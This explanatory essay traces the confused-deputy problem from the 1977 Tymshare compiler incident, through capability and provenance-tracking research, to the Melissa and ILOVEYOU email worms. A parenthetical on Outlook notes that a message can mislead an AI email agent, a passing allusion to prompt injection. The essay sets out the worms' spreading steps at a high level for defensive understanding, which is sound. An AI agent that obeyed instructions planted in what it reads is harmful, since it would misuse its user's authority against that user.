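# Why security rules for AI agents often follow incidents: the confused-deputy problem from 1977 to language-model agents

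## What a confused deputy is

A confused deputy is a computer program that misuses its authority at the request of a less privileged party. Authority here means the power to carry out an action on a resource, such as writing a file or sending an email. The program carries out an action that the requester could not carry out directly. It is called a deputy because it acts for someone else, and the confusion is over whom it is acting for at a given moment.

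Norm Hardy named the flaw in *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page paper from October 1988. The paper describes how a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) destroyed a company's billing records. The same flaw has since appeared in mail programs, web browsers, cloud services and, most recently, language models connected to tools. Hardy's story is also an early example of engineers writing a security rule after a loss.

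### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy, an operating-system designer, calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The events took place around 1977, about eleven years before he published it, at Tymshare, a California company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran programs on Tymshare's machines from terminals in their own offices and paid by use. *An Interview with Ann Hardy* (Yost, 2012) records that the company charged ten dollars an hour in its early years and later added a little for processor cycles. Ann Hardy, Norm's wife, had written Tymshare's version of its first operating system. Because it charged by use, Tymshare depended on its usage records to know what customers owed.

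The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and a user started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT. The user could also name a file where the compiler would write optional debugging output. So far the compiler needed only the user's own permissions.

Tymshare's staff then wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to collect statistics and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name fixed in the compiler's code. The compiler now needed permission to write in the SYSX directory no matter who ran it. The staff gave it a "home files license", which the operating system treated as permission for a program to write to files in its own home directory, in this case SYSX.

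SYSX also held the billing information, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which covered SYSX, and opened the file. Tymshare lost the billing information when the debugging output overwrote it.

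Hardy does not say how much money was at stake or whether the user meant any harm. Mischief is plausible, since the Computer History Museum reports that some users of Tymshare's network deliberately attacked it, often successfully. But a user who typed the file's name by accident would also have destroyed it.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs, which are all checks inside the compiler. The compiler could refuse to write output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX. However, the directory had no such name when the programmer wrote the output code, and a person with legitimate access to SYSX might well want debugging output there. It could refuse only the name (SYSX)BILL, but that would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to modify the compiler whenever a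 new one appeared. Each check copies into the compiler a fact about who may write where, and people change those facts without thinking about compilers.

The case was more than a programming slip. According to Hardy, the code for the debugging output was correct until the staff added the home files license, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it. To catch the problem in advance, whoever granted that license, which concerned statistics, would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy adds that even then, it is not clear what that person should have done.

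### Two sources of authority

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. A user who typed RUN (SYSX)FORT gave the compiler the user's own authority while the job ran, and the license gave it Tymshare's authority over SYSX. The compiler served two masters, in his phrase, and could not keep their authorities apart. It should have written the statistics under the license and the debugging output under the user's authority alone, but a request to open a file for writing could specify only the file's name, not which authority should justify the request.

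In security engineering, a principal is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf someone or something acts. The compiler had two principals, the user and Tymshare. To designate a resource is to specify which one you mean, for instance by giving a file name. The user could designate the billing file, since anybody can type a name, but had no authority over it. The compiler had that authority, but its own work never required it to designate that file. Destroying the records took both the user's designation and the compiler's authority.

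A program has ambient authority when its authority applies to any request it makes, without the program specifying which authority it means to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person who walks up to it is worthy. The paper's example is Unix, where a program presents no credentials when it asks to open a file, and the request simply succeeds or fails. Hardy describes the protection in Tymshare's system as much like that of Unix. When the compiler tried to open the billing file while carrying out a user's request, the system allowed it because of the compiler's license.

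The most familiar way to control access to a resource is to attach an access-control list, which specifies who may do what with it. Schroeder and Saltzer (1971), in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, described protection hardware for Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with industrial partners. They explain that every segment of stored information on Multics has such a list of permitted users, and the system checks the name of the user for whom a process is running against this list.

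Access lists do not solve the problem, even if STAT and BILL have separate lists. Hardy leaves showing this as an exercise for the reader. If the compiler runs under the name of whoever started it, STAT's list has to include every user, because the compiler must be able to write to STAT on every run. Any user can then overwrite the statistics directly. If the compiler runs under its own name, STAT's list can include it and BILL's list can leave it out, which protects the billing file. But a user can still give (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler will overwrite its own statistics. The compiler also has to write into users' files. If Alice and Bob have each put the compiler on the list for their output files, Alice can name Bob's file and the compiler will overwrite it.

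Hardy anticipates the half-solution with a reminder that STAT needs protection too. The general point is about least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the authority its present task needs. A license for STAT alone, rather than for the whole directory, would have saved Tymshare's billing records. It would have made the damage smaller and left the flaw in place. (Retellings tend to lose this. Miller and colleagues have the compiler hold write access to BILL because it stores billing information there, whereas in Hardy's version the compiler had no business with that file at all.)

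### Tymshare's repair

After the loss, Tymshare added a system call (a request a program can make to the operating system) that let a program "switch hats" and select one of its two authorities. The compiler could now open STAT under its license and the debugging file under the user's authority. If the user typed (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file, the request to open it would fail.

This was a better repair than any of the name checks because it addressed the cause of the problem. The compiler no longer needed a list of forbidden files; it only needed to use the right authority for each job. But Hardy says it soon became clear that some applications needed more than two authorities. He gives no example, though a chain of programs would produce one. If a user runs an accounting package that has a license of its own, and the package calls the compiler, a request to open a file might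 rest on the authority of the user, the package or the compiler. A switch with two positions cannot express that. The new call also did not cover Tymshare's authority mechanisms for things other than files, and the changes it required were spread around the system. It protected only programs written to use it.

Meanwhile, the rule that decided whether a program could open a file kept growing. Each clause that Tymshare added to permit some category of access opened security holes in programs that had been secure, as the home files license had done to the compiler, and each restriction broke programs that had been working legitimately. The last time Hardy wrote the rule out, it contained fourteen boolean operators ("and"s and "or"s). He does not say how many of them Tymshare added before the billing loss and how many after, so the number is better evidence of repeated patching than of the response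 to one incident.

Hardy concluded that patching was the wrong approach and that a program should refer to a file by a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names the file and grants the right to use it. He had a stake in that conclusion as senior architect at Key Logic, whose product KeyKOS was a capability-based operating system. Brock, Hsu and Weber (2016) record that KeyKOS grew out of Gnosis, a system developed at Tymshare, and that Ann Hardy founded Key Logic to continue developing it after McDonnell-Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984. The history therefore comes from one participant who wrote about a decade later and had an alternative to sell, which is a reason for some caution about the details of what happened in 1977. The case for the flaw itself depends less on his account, because a reader can verify it by tracing the permissions on paper.

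### The Trojan horse

Hardy mentions in passing a "companion problem", the Trojan horse, which is a program that uses the authority of the person who runs it to do something harmful. Typing RUN (SYSX)FORT gave the compiler all of the user's authority, though it only needed to read one source file and write some output. If a dishonest programmer had written the compiler, it could have copied or erased the user's other files.

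A Trojan horse is a malicious program that an innocent person runs, while a confused deputy is a legitimate program that receives an improper request. Saltzer and Schroeder's *Protection of Computer Information* describes a defence against Trojan horses, which is to let what it calls a borrowed program access the data but prevent it from releasing the information. A former summer employee of Key Logic recalled on the memorial site ForeverMissed in November 2018 that KeyKOS was built to protect both applications from malicious users and users' data from applications.

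Confused deputies and Trojan horses need different remedies. Vetting a program's author is a sensible precaution against Trojan horses, but it would not have helped Tymshare, whose own staff had installed and modified the compiler. A remedy for one problem can even make the other worse. Karp (2019) proposed a quick check in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a message to a mailing list. Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the system has a confused-deputy vulnerability. Karp expected people to answer that Bob should log in to Carol's service as Alice, and he objected that this grossly violates the principle of least authority (a close relative of least privilege). To handle one request, Bob would gain the ability to do anything there that Alice can do. This removes the confused-deputy problem,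 but Alice now has to trust Bob completely, and Trojan horses exploit that kind of trust.

### Three dates

At Tymshare, the repair came after the damage. It is hard to judge from anecdotes whether this is the usual order, because a little freedom in choosing what counts as "the incident" and "the rule" can make almost any history fit. Specifying three dates for each system leaves less room for this.

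The warning date is when someone first described the flaw in public. The incident date is when the first documented harm occurred, meaning an event that affected real users, data or systems. If researchers demonstrate and report a flaw with no known victim, that is a disclosure, which can set the warning date but never the incident date. The default date is when the safer behaviour became standard, so that people got it without asking. If the warning came years before the incident and the default only after it, the system's makers could have known about the flaw and waited to fix it. If the default came before any incident, the rule was in time.

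The Tymshare incident happened in about 1977, but the date of the first warning depends on how strictly one defines a warning. Among the works discussed here, the earliest clear public description of this flaw is Hardy's in 1988, about eleven years after the harm. However, the situation that produces the flaw was familiar well before 1977. In 1971, Schroeder and Saltzer discussed a user who lets another user reach sensitive data only through a program that audits each reference, and such a program is a deputy in every respect. Their hardware also checked references across protection boundaries automatically. Schroeder's 1972 thesis, *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, is about programs that have to work together without trusting one another. Neither work warns that a user might type the name of the billing file, so 1988 is the safer warning date for the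 flaw and 1971 is a fair one for the general concern.

Hardy does not say when the call for switching hats, which let a program choose the authority it was using, went into service. Even once it was available, programmers had to remember to use it. If they didn't, their programs would go on opening files under whichever authority sufficed.

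## What capabilities prevent and what they do not

Most of the remedy for Tymshare's problem existed before the company lost its billing file. Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in a 1966 paper, which Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) identifies as the origin of the subject. Hardy had heard of the idea before the incident and thought it "neat and tidy", but he did not think it necessary until the compiler overwrote the billing records.

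### Rules from 1975

General rules for protection were also in print. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed eight design principles in 1975. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published five the year before, based on his experience with Multics. He and Schroeder offered the longer list because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time.

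Two of the principles, least privilege and complete mediation, apply directly to the compiler. The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but Saltzer and Schroeder add that it also makes auditing easier, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, so the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone may have changed the permission in the meantime.

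Tymshare's system arguably followed the principle of complete mediation when it lost the file. It checked the request and correctly identified the source as a licensed program, but it did not check who had supplied the file's name. Least privilege would have limited the damage but not prevented it. Saltzer and Schroeder say that the principles work best as warnings and are not absolute rules.

### The compiler with capabilities

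The same 1975 paper calls a capability an unforgeable ticket, meaning that a program cannot make one for itself. A file name can be forged, as Habitat Chronicles points out, because anyone can type any string of characters. A program can get a capability only by creating the resource, receiving the capability from another program that already has it, or starting out with it.

Under this scheme, Hardy explains, Tymshare's staff would give the compiler a capability to write to STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler another capability, for the file that should receive it. The compiler would then write the statistics using its own capability and the debugging output using the user's. It would need no file names, and the operating system would not have to look up who may write where, because the capability itself grants permission.

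Suppose a user wants to destroy BILL. Typing (SYSX)BILL does not work, because the compiler needs a capability and cannot turn a string of characters into one. The user would have to pass a capability for BILL, but doesn't have one. A user who did could overwrite the file without the compiler. The compiler has no capability for BILL either, since its work requires only STAT. The same reasoning protects STAT from the user, which access lists could not do, and stops Alice from writing her output to Bob's file.

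Capabilities also prevent the original bug from arising as it did, when a new license changed what older code could do. Under Hardy's scheme, the staff would add one capability for the statistics and some code that uses it, and the debugging code would still write to the file designated by the user's capability. Capabilities provide some protection against Trojan horses as well, because a dishonest compiler could reach only the files that the user had passed to it.

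People could still choose files by name in a capability system. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of opening a document in Microsoft Word. Ordinarily, the operating system shows a list of files and gives Word the name of the one the user picks. Word then opens that file by name, and could open any other file the user is allowed to open. In a capability version, the operating system would open the chosen file itself and give Word access to that file only. The user would still pick the file from the same list in the same way.

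### Why access-control lists are not equivalent

Many researchers thought that access-control lists and capabilities were two ways of recording the same thing. Miller and colleagues trace this belief to the access matrix, a table that Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource, and each cell contains what that subject may do with that resource. Here is the compiler's situation as an access matrix, while it is working for Alice:

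| | STAT | BILL | Alice's output file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | write | none | write |
| Billing program | none | write | none |
| Alice | none | none | write |

An access-control list is a column of this table, stored with the file, and a list of capabilities is a row, stored with the program. The cells are the same either way, so the choice seems to affect only where the system keeps them.

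The table above accurately describes both kinds of system, but only the one with access lists has the flaw. There, Alice can type STAT's name and the compiler will overwrite the file, whereas with capabilities she has no way to refer to STAT when she calls the compiler. Miller and colleagues explain that the table is a snapshot, which omits the rules for how its cells may change and hides which way the references point. An access list points from a file to its users, so a program needs a separate way to identify the file, usually a name. A capability points from the program to the file, so it can both identify the file and authorize its use.

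They also define seven properties of protection systems, two of which matter most for confused deputies. "No designation without authority" means anyone who can refer to a resource also has the authority to use it. A system of access lists cannot have this property, because names and permissions reach the operating system by separate routes. "No ambient authority" means a program must select which authority to use each time it accesses something. A system in which every reference carries its own authority meets this requirement, since choosing the resource also chooses the authority.

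A system can lack ambient authority and still have confused deputies. The paper's example is someone who has a ring of distinct keys but has lost track of what each one was for, and so tries each one until the door opens. Tymshare's system call for switching hats had a similar weakness. The compiler could select an authority, but it still received the file's name separately, and a programmer had to match the two correctly.

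Miller and colleagues conclude that avoiding confused deputies is hopeless with ambient authority and easiest when designation and authority are inseparable. They claim only that this inseparability makes the common kind of attack impossible, where a malicious party designates a resource it is not allowed to access. They say no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

A formal proof that the two systems differ came in 2016 from Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's authority when it writes to a memory location. Under the capability rules, a program cannot even obtain a reference for writing to a location unless it may write there. Both sets of rules prevent unauthorized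 direct writes. However, a program that merely stores a reference it could never use will run under access control and halt under capabilities. (Chander, Dean and Mitchell had proved an equivalence in 2001, but for a model of capabilities in which a program could designate a resource without having authority over it.)

### Attacks that pass no reference

Rajani and colleagues also found that capabilities do not prevent every confused-deputy attack. To make this claim precise, they wrote what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

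Imagine a program with a gap in it. An attacker can fill the gap with any code, which runs with the attacker's own limited authority. Now list the memory locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every location on the list:

- **No control:** the location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker puts in the gap.
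- **Direct write:** the attacker could have written that final value there without help, using only its own authority.

A confused-deputy attack requires an attacker who can control a value through the deputy but could not have written it directly. Access control allows this attack on the compiler, because a user who names BILL as the output file determines what ends up in BILL without being able to write there directly. The capability rules prevent it for the compiler's output command.

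Their counterexample is one line of code. A deputy is allowed to write to a protected location, H. The attacker cannot write to H but can write to another location, A. The deputy reads A and writes 41 to H if A contains "true", or 42 otherwise.

If the attacker puts "true" in A, the deputy writes 41 to H, and if the attacker puts "false" there, it writes 42. The attacker therefore has some control over H without the authority to write to it directly, so both conditions fail and this counts as a confused-deputy attack. The deputy already had a reference to H, which it had good reason to hold, and it wrote where its programmer intended. The capability rules don't catch the attack because they check only references, and the attacker supplied only data.

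In another of their examples, the deputy copies the contents of A to H, so the attacker chooses the exact value written. Rajani and colleagues say this could represent SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a website text that the site passes to its database as part of a command. They call this kind of influence implicit designation. Capabilities stop attacks that rely on explicit designation, as at Tymshare, where the user named the file.

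The definition is strict and would condemn a good deal of proper behaviour. One could object that a program which writes 41 or 42 depending on its input isn't confused at all. Similarly, a compiler that charges by the size of the source file rightly lets every user influence the billing records. The paper allows for this through what it calls endorsement, in which a programmer marks a piece of code as deliberately acting on another party's behalf and the definition then exempts it. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which influences are legitimate, and the formal definition cannot help with that decision.

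The disagreement with Miller and colleagues is therefore smaller than it appears. Their most explicit claim covers only confused-deputy attacks in which the attacker designates the resource, and the 2016 results support it. Rajani and colleagues take the earlier paper to suggest something broader, that confused-deputy attacks are impossible once designation carries authority.

They also prove that capabilities would stop every attack under two restrictions. Privileged code must start without a reference to any protected location the attacker wants to change, and memory must contain no such reference for it to pick up. They concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy that met them would have no authority worth misusing. For example, the compiler could not have its capability for STAT without an endorsement.

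### Recording where data came from

The problem in the counterexample lay in the data rather than the reference, so a system must track data to stop the attack. Rajani and colleagues therefore use provenance tracking, which records which data came from whom. Their system labels every value with how far to trust it, based on whose data went into it. Before a program writes to a location, the system compares the labels with the trust that the location requires. It blocks the write if the value came from someone less trusted, unless the programmer has endorsed that code.

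The simpler of their two designs tracks values as a program reads and copies them. It stops the deputy that copies A to H, because the copied value keeps the attacker's label. The deputy that chooses between 41 and 42 is not stopped, because both numbers are constants in its own code and so have the most trusted label.

To catch that case, the fuller design also keeps a label for the point the program has reached. When the deputy enters a branch that depends on A, this label drops to the attacker's level until the branch ends, and the system blocks any write to H in the meantime, whatever the value. The authors prove that this design prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, apart from code the programmer has endorsed, without restricting how people write programs.

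The drawbacks are extra work while the program runs and some false alarms. The table shows the results for five of the examples from Rajani and colleagues. The last two have no attacker, so a system that blocks them stops a harmless program.

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Full tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker supplies the reference | attack works | blocked | blocked | blocked |
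| Attacker supplies the value | attack works | attack works | blocked | blocked |
| Attacker supplies the condition for a branch | attack works | attack works | attack works | blocked |
| Harmless copy of less trusted data | runs | runs | blocked | blocked |
| Harmless branch on less trusted data | runs | runs | runs | blocked |

These results cover only a very small language, and the authors did not measure the overhead in a working system. The model also deals only with writing, so neither the definition nor the proofs apply if an attacker induces a deputy to reveal a secret. Still, the basic idea has proved useful well beyond this setting. Some designs for language-model agents, such as CaMeL, combine capabilities with a record of where data came from.

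### Why mainstream systems kept access-control lists

In 2017, Habitat Chronicles wrote that every mainstream operating system, from Windows to Android, still relied on access-control lists. Advocates of capabilities attribute much of this to misunderstanding. Miller and colleagues discuss three "myths": that the two approaches are equivalent, that capability systems cannot confine a program (keep it from passing on information or authority), and that nobody can revoke access granted by a capability. They say people have cited the supposed confinement and revocation problems as reasons to avoid capabilities.

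"Capability Myths Demolished" traces the confinement myth to a 1984 paper by Boebert, which imagines a system with secret and non-secret files. Alice, who works at the non-secret level, has a capability to write to a non-secret file and stores that capability in the file. Bob, who works at the secret level, is allowed to read non-secret files, so he can pick up the capability and use it to copy secrets into the file. Boebert concluded that a pure capability machine could not prevent this.

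The argument assumes that a capability can travel anywhere data can. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems treat the two separately, so a system can let Bob read data from the lower level without letting him read capabilities. Boebert's result does hold for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, but later authors dropped that qualification. Gong cited Boebert in 1989 for a claim about classic capability systems in general. Karger's 1988 thesis said that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, then described eight pages later how KeyKOS had solved it. Versions of the claim were still appearing in 2001.

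This is good evidence that a mistake circulated among researchers, but it doesn't show that the mistake determined what companies built. The people telling the story were also partisan. Shapiro, for instance, had built a capability-based operating system called EROS. Habitat Chronicles, which is just as partisan, adds some human reasons: people don't like to hear that they are doing everything wrong, academics form tribes, and engineers are wary of novelty, often with good reason.

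More careful reservations came before the supposed myths. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder praised capabilities for their efficiency, simplicity and flexibility, then described what could go wrong. Suppose Doe gives Smith a capability to read a file and later realizes that the file contains something confidential. Smith has stored a copy of the capability, and Doe cannot disable it. In the basic design, Doe can only destroy the original file, which may disrupt other people who are using it.

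Redell had proposed an answer in 1974, and the 1975 paper discusses it. Doe gives Smith a capability for an intermediate object that forwards requests to the file. To end Smith's access, Doe turns off the forwarding. Miller and colleagues point out that this also cuts off anyone to whom Smith has passed the capability, since all of them depend on the same forwarder. Capability systems therefore do allow access to be revoked, but Doe has to set up the forwarder before sharing the file, whereas with an access list Doe can delete Smith's name later.

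Administering capabilities is a harder problem. The administrator of a shared system will want to know who can read a particular file. An access list gives an apparent answer, although somebody may have permission to change the list. With capabilities, the administrator would have to search the whole system for copies of the file's capabilities and work out who could reach each copy. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that Redell's forwarders helped only slightly with this. They recommended confining freely copied capabilities to the lowest layer of a system and putting something like access lists on top, where people could see and control the permissions.

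Miller and colleagues have a partial reply. In the systems they defend, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has a capability to communicate with him, so an administrator can limit where authority might spread by limiting those connections. They also argue that access lists are manageable only because they cover a fairly stable set of user accounts. Such lists are too coarse to give each running program just the authority it needs. Both points are fair, but neither provides the simple list of who has access today that an organization may reasonably want.

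Compatibility is the other practical obstacle, though the evidence for this comes more from how the systems work than from any company's stated reasons. Existing programs expect to open files by name, so removing that power breaks them until someone rewrites them. Adding capabilities alongside the old mechanisms avoids the rewrite but keeps the ambient authority. Hardy reports that in some systems that tried this, the combined disadvantages outweighed the combined advantages, and he concludes that capabilities have to be the foundation. He also says that his fears about overhead proved wrong, because his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists and performed very well. Even if so, customers with many existing programs would still have had to rewrite them.

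### Capability ideas that spread

Capabilities nevertheless became part of ordinary computing, usually under other names. The most common example is the Unix file descriptor. When a program opens a file by name, the operating system checks the permissions and returns a small number, the descriptor, which refers to an entry in a table that only the operating system can change. The program then reads or writes through the descriptor. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar mixture, in which an access list decides who gets access and something like a capability handles each use afterwards. Miller and colleagues describe descriptors as nearly equivalent to the capabilities they favour. One difference is that an access list governs the channel programs use to pass descriptors to each other.

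A descriptor helps when the user's side opens the file. When a Unix user redirects a program's output to a file, for example, the command shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens the file with the user's authority and passes the program only the descriptor. If Tymshare's compiler had received its debugging file this way, an attempt to send the output to BILL would have failed before the compiler started. A descriptor does not help if the deputy itself opens the wrong file, because the confusion happens before the descriptor exists.

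Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, takes this further. A program in its capability mode cannot look up files by name in the shared file system and has to use descriptors it has inherited or received. Capsicum is a counterexample to Hardy's view that capabilities must come first, because it works within a conventional Unix system. The Firefox browser uses a related idea. Rajani and colleagues describe its "security membrane", which intercepts objects that pass between websites' domains and restricts them according to the browser's policies.

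The word "capabilities" also spread, which has caused some confusion. Linux uses it for a fixed set of privileges, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file. Such a privilege does not refer to a particular file, and a program uses it without selecting it, so it is a form of ambient authority.

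## Email and office documents

A program on a Windows computer in the 1990s had much the same ambient authority as Tymshare's compiler. It could do almost anything the person who started it could do, including read their files and send mail in their name. This was tolerable as long as people knew when they were starting a program. Microsoft Office made that harder to know, because a Word document could contain macros, small programs that carry out a series of commands automatically. Opening a document from a stranger could therefore run code the stranger had written.

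### Concept and the warnings before it

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in the summer of 1995. When a user opened an infected document, its macros copied themselves into Normal.dot, a template that Word uses automatically. Every document the user then saved with the Save As command carried the virus. It did little other harm. According to Indiana University's *In Microsoft Word, what is the Prank macro or Concept virus?*, an infected copy of Word would save documents only as templates, but their contents were intact. The other symptom was a box containing just the number 1.

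*MS-Word Macro Viruses* records that in August 1995 Microsoft accidentally shipped the Concept virus to hundreds of computer manufacturers, on a CD-ROM for testing software with Windows 95. The Christian Science Monitor also reported the accident at the time, in *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. The article quoted Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, who called Concept "a wake-up call" and said that the same thing could happen to many other applications.

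Antivirus researchers had expected something like it. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Macro Viruses*, Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed macro viruses in the 1980s, and Harold Highland wrote a security paper about them in 1989. Researchers were even puzzled that such viruses had not become common in the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect. *Introduction to Macro Viruses* explains that they did not become common in Lotus because its macros could reach files only through the menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on their screens.

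In December 1994, the researcher Joel McNamara wrote two demonstration viruses, one for Word and one for Excel, to show that Microsoft's programs were vulnerable to macro viruses. CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer-incident team, later listed both among six macro viruses "currently in the wild", so they may also have spread to users' computers. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 macro virus variants for Word and other products.

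### Melissa

Concept spread only as fast as people exchanged documents. Melissa did not have to wait for them, because it sent its own email. CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of computer attacks, began to hear about it on the afternoon of Friday, 26 March 1999. The message had the subject "Important Message From", followed by the name of the person whose computer had sent it, and a Word document was attached. If the recipient opened the document in Word 97 or Word 2000 with macros enabled, the virus went through these steps:

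1. It lowered Word's security settings, so that macros would run in future without a warning.
2. It looked in the Windows registry, where programs store settings, for a mark showing that it had already sent its mail.
3. If it found no mark, it used Outlook, Microsoft's email program, to send an infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read. An entry could be a mailing list with many more people on it.
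4. It copied itself into Normal.dot and so into the user's other documents.

Melissa could spread by email if Outlook was installed, even if the victim did not use it to read mail. It could also attach one of the victim's own documents and so leak confidential information. CERT/CC knew of no new vulnerability that the virus exploited. Microsoft had designed Word to run macros and Outlook to send mail for other programs, and Melissa used both features.

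Melissa spread widely even though Word could warn people before it ran a macro. The Energy Department thought the risk of damage was low because of these warnings. GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony to Congress by its auditing agency, reports that by Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organizations. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. These numbers come from CERT/CC, which depended on organizations to report their own infections, so they are more likely too low than too high. GAO told Congress that no data existed to quantify the damage, though some reports put it in the billions of dollars.

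GAO also predicted that the next virus would probably spread faster, do more damage and be harder to detect. At first, Microsoft (1999) advised users to delete the message unopened and to set Word's macro protection properly. That summer it released an optional update, described in its *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update*, that made Outlook warn users about attached programs and require them to save such files to disk before opening them. The update dealt only with attachments, and Outlook still sent mail for any program that used its programming interface.

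### ILOVEYOU

The next virus arrived on 4 May 2000. That morning Elias Levy wrote to the security mailing list Bugtraq that it would not normally be worth discussing there because it "exploits no new flaws" (Levy (2000), in *ILOVEYOU worm*). The virus came in an email with an attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ".TXT" suggested a text file, but the ".vbs" marked it as a VBScript program, which Windows could run through its Windows Scripting Host. When a user double-clicked the attachment, Outlook started the script without warning that it was a program (Sophos, *ILOVEYOU the love bug virus 20 years on*).

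The script then used Outlook to mail itself to every entry in every address book, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. Recipients usually recognized the sender because the messages came from their own contacts. The script also overwrote certain types of files with copies of itself, making them difficult or impossible to recover.

The best-documented count is from CERT/CC (2000), which by 5 p.m. on 8 May had received reports from more than 650 sites, covering more than 500,000 computers. This count is surely too low, since most victims had no reason to contact CERT/CC, but it is a tally of reports. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) estimates 47 million.

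The cost figures are weaker. Experts who testified to Congress within a week of the outbreak gave damage estimates ranging from $950 million in North America to $6 billion worldwide, according to News On 6. A congresswoman attributed a figure of more than $15 billion to the insurer Lloyd's of London. Few companies could have worked out their losses so soon. The evidence of disruption is better. CNN (2020) reports that the House of Commons, Ford and Microsoft itself had to take email servers offline.

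### Trojan horse or confused deputy

Melissa and ILOVEYOU both combined a Trojan horse with a confused deputy. Opening the attachment was the Trojan-horse part, because the user started a malicious program that ran with the user's authority. At that point, no deputy had misused its authority. Concept went no further than this, so it was only a Trojan horse.

Outlook's part in the attacks is closer to Hardy's story. Outlook had access to the address book and could send mail in the user's name. It offered both to other programs through what Microsoft calls an object model, a set of commands by which one program can operate another. When a script used those commands, Outlook carried them out as though the user had given them. (An AI agent that handles someone's email is in a similar position, though a message can mislead it without containing a program.)

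The confused-deputy label fits imperfectly, because a script running as the user already had the same authority under Windows as Outlook did. With more code, it could probably have read the addresses and contacted a mail server without Outlook. The label fits better if the requester is the person who wrote the script, a stranger with no right to send mail in the user's name. Outlook's interface made sending that mail easy, and Microsoft could add a check there.

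### The Outlook update

Microsoft announced such a check on 15 May 2000, eleven days after the outbreak. Microsoft (2000) called it an "unprecedented step" to limit popular features for security. The company had planned to release the Outlook E-mail Security Update the following week but did not do so until 7 June.

The update stopped users from opening attachments of types that could contain programs, such as .exe and .vbs files. It also disabled scripts inside email messages and added warnings when programs tried to use Outlook, which Microsoft's *OL2000* describes to developers. If a program tried to read addresses, Outlook asked the user for permission, and the user could grant access for up to ten minutes. If a program tried to send a message, Outlook displayed a warning and kept the Yes button inactive for five seconds, while No worked immediately. Microsoft also foresaw that a malicious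 program might try to answer for the user, so it blocked programs from dismissing the warnings or pressing Outlook's Send button.

These checks could not distinguish a worm from a mail merge, which sends a personalized letter to a list of contacts, because in both cases a program reads addresses and sends many messages. Microsoft's *Description of known issues with the Outlook E-mail Security Update* says a merge to 100 people would now take more than eight minutes, because the user had to wait five seconds before approving each message. Palm and Windows handheld devices needed permission every time they synchronized with Outlook. InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft's Security Moves* adds that the update also affected business software from Siebel and SAP, and antivirus programs, whose scans were likely to set off the warnings. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Love Bug Fix*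 (2000) suggested that the fix might affect users more than the worms had.

Microsoft changed the update before releasing it because customers objected. The version it first described allowed no exceptions to the address-book warnings. By June, administrators whose organizations kept security settings on a server could choose which attachments to block and when warnings would appear, but individual users could not.

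Microsoft's *Description of known interoperability issues with the Outlook E-mail Security update* explains that the update did not block Word, Excel and PowerPoint files because those programs had their own macro settings, which it tightened instead. It did block files from Microsoft Access, a database program without such settings. Melissa's Word document would therefore still have reached its victims. They would have relied on Word to block the macro or, failing that, on Outlook to warn them when the macro tried to send mail.

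Steven Sinofsky, who ran Office at the time, later doubted that warnings work at all. In a memoir quoted in The Register's *Ex-Microsoft Office chief reflects on early malware* (2020), he wrote that people in the middle of a task ignore them because "no one reads text when there is an OK button right there". The delay and the preselected No were attempts to make the warnings harder to ignore, but if he is right, blocking attachments was the stronger measure because it left the user nothing to click.

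In June 2000, an interviewer for Microsoft's own press service asked Sinofsky why the company had not built these protections in from the start. He replied that software makers can hardly prepare an update until they know what attackers are targeting (Microsoft, 2000). That may be a fair answer for Melissa, but it does not explain ILOVEYOU, which used Outlook in the same way thirteen months later, after GAO had predicted something worse. eWeek's *10 Years With Melissa, the Worm that Changed the World* concludes that Melissa wasn't enough to make Microsoft change.

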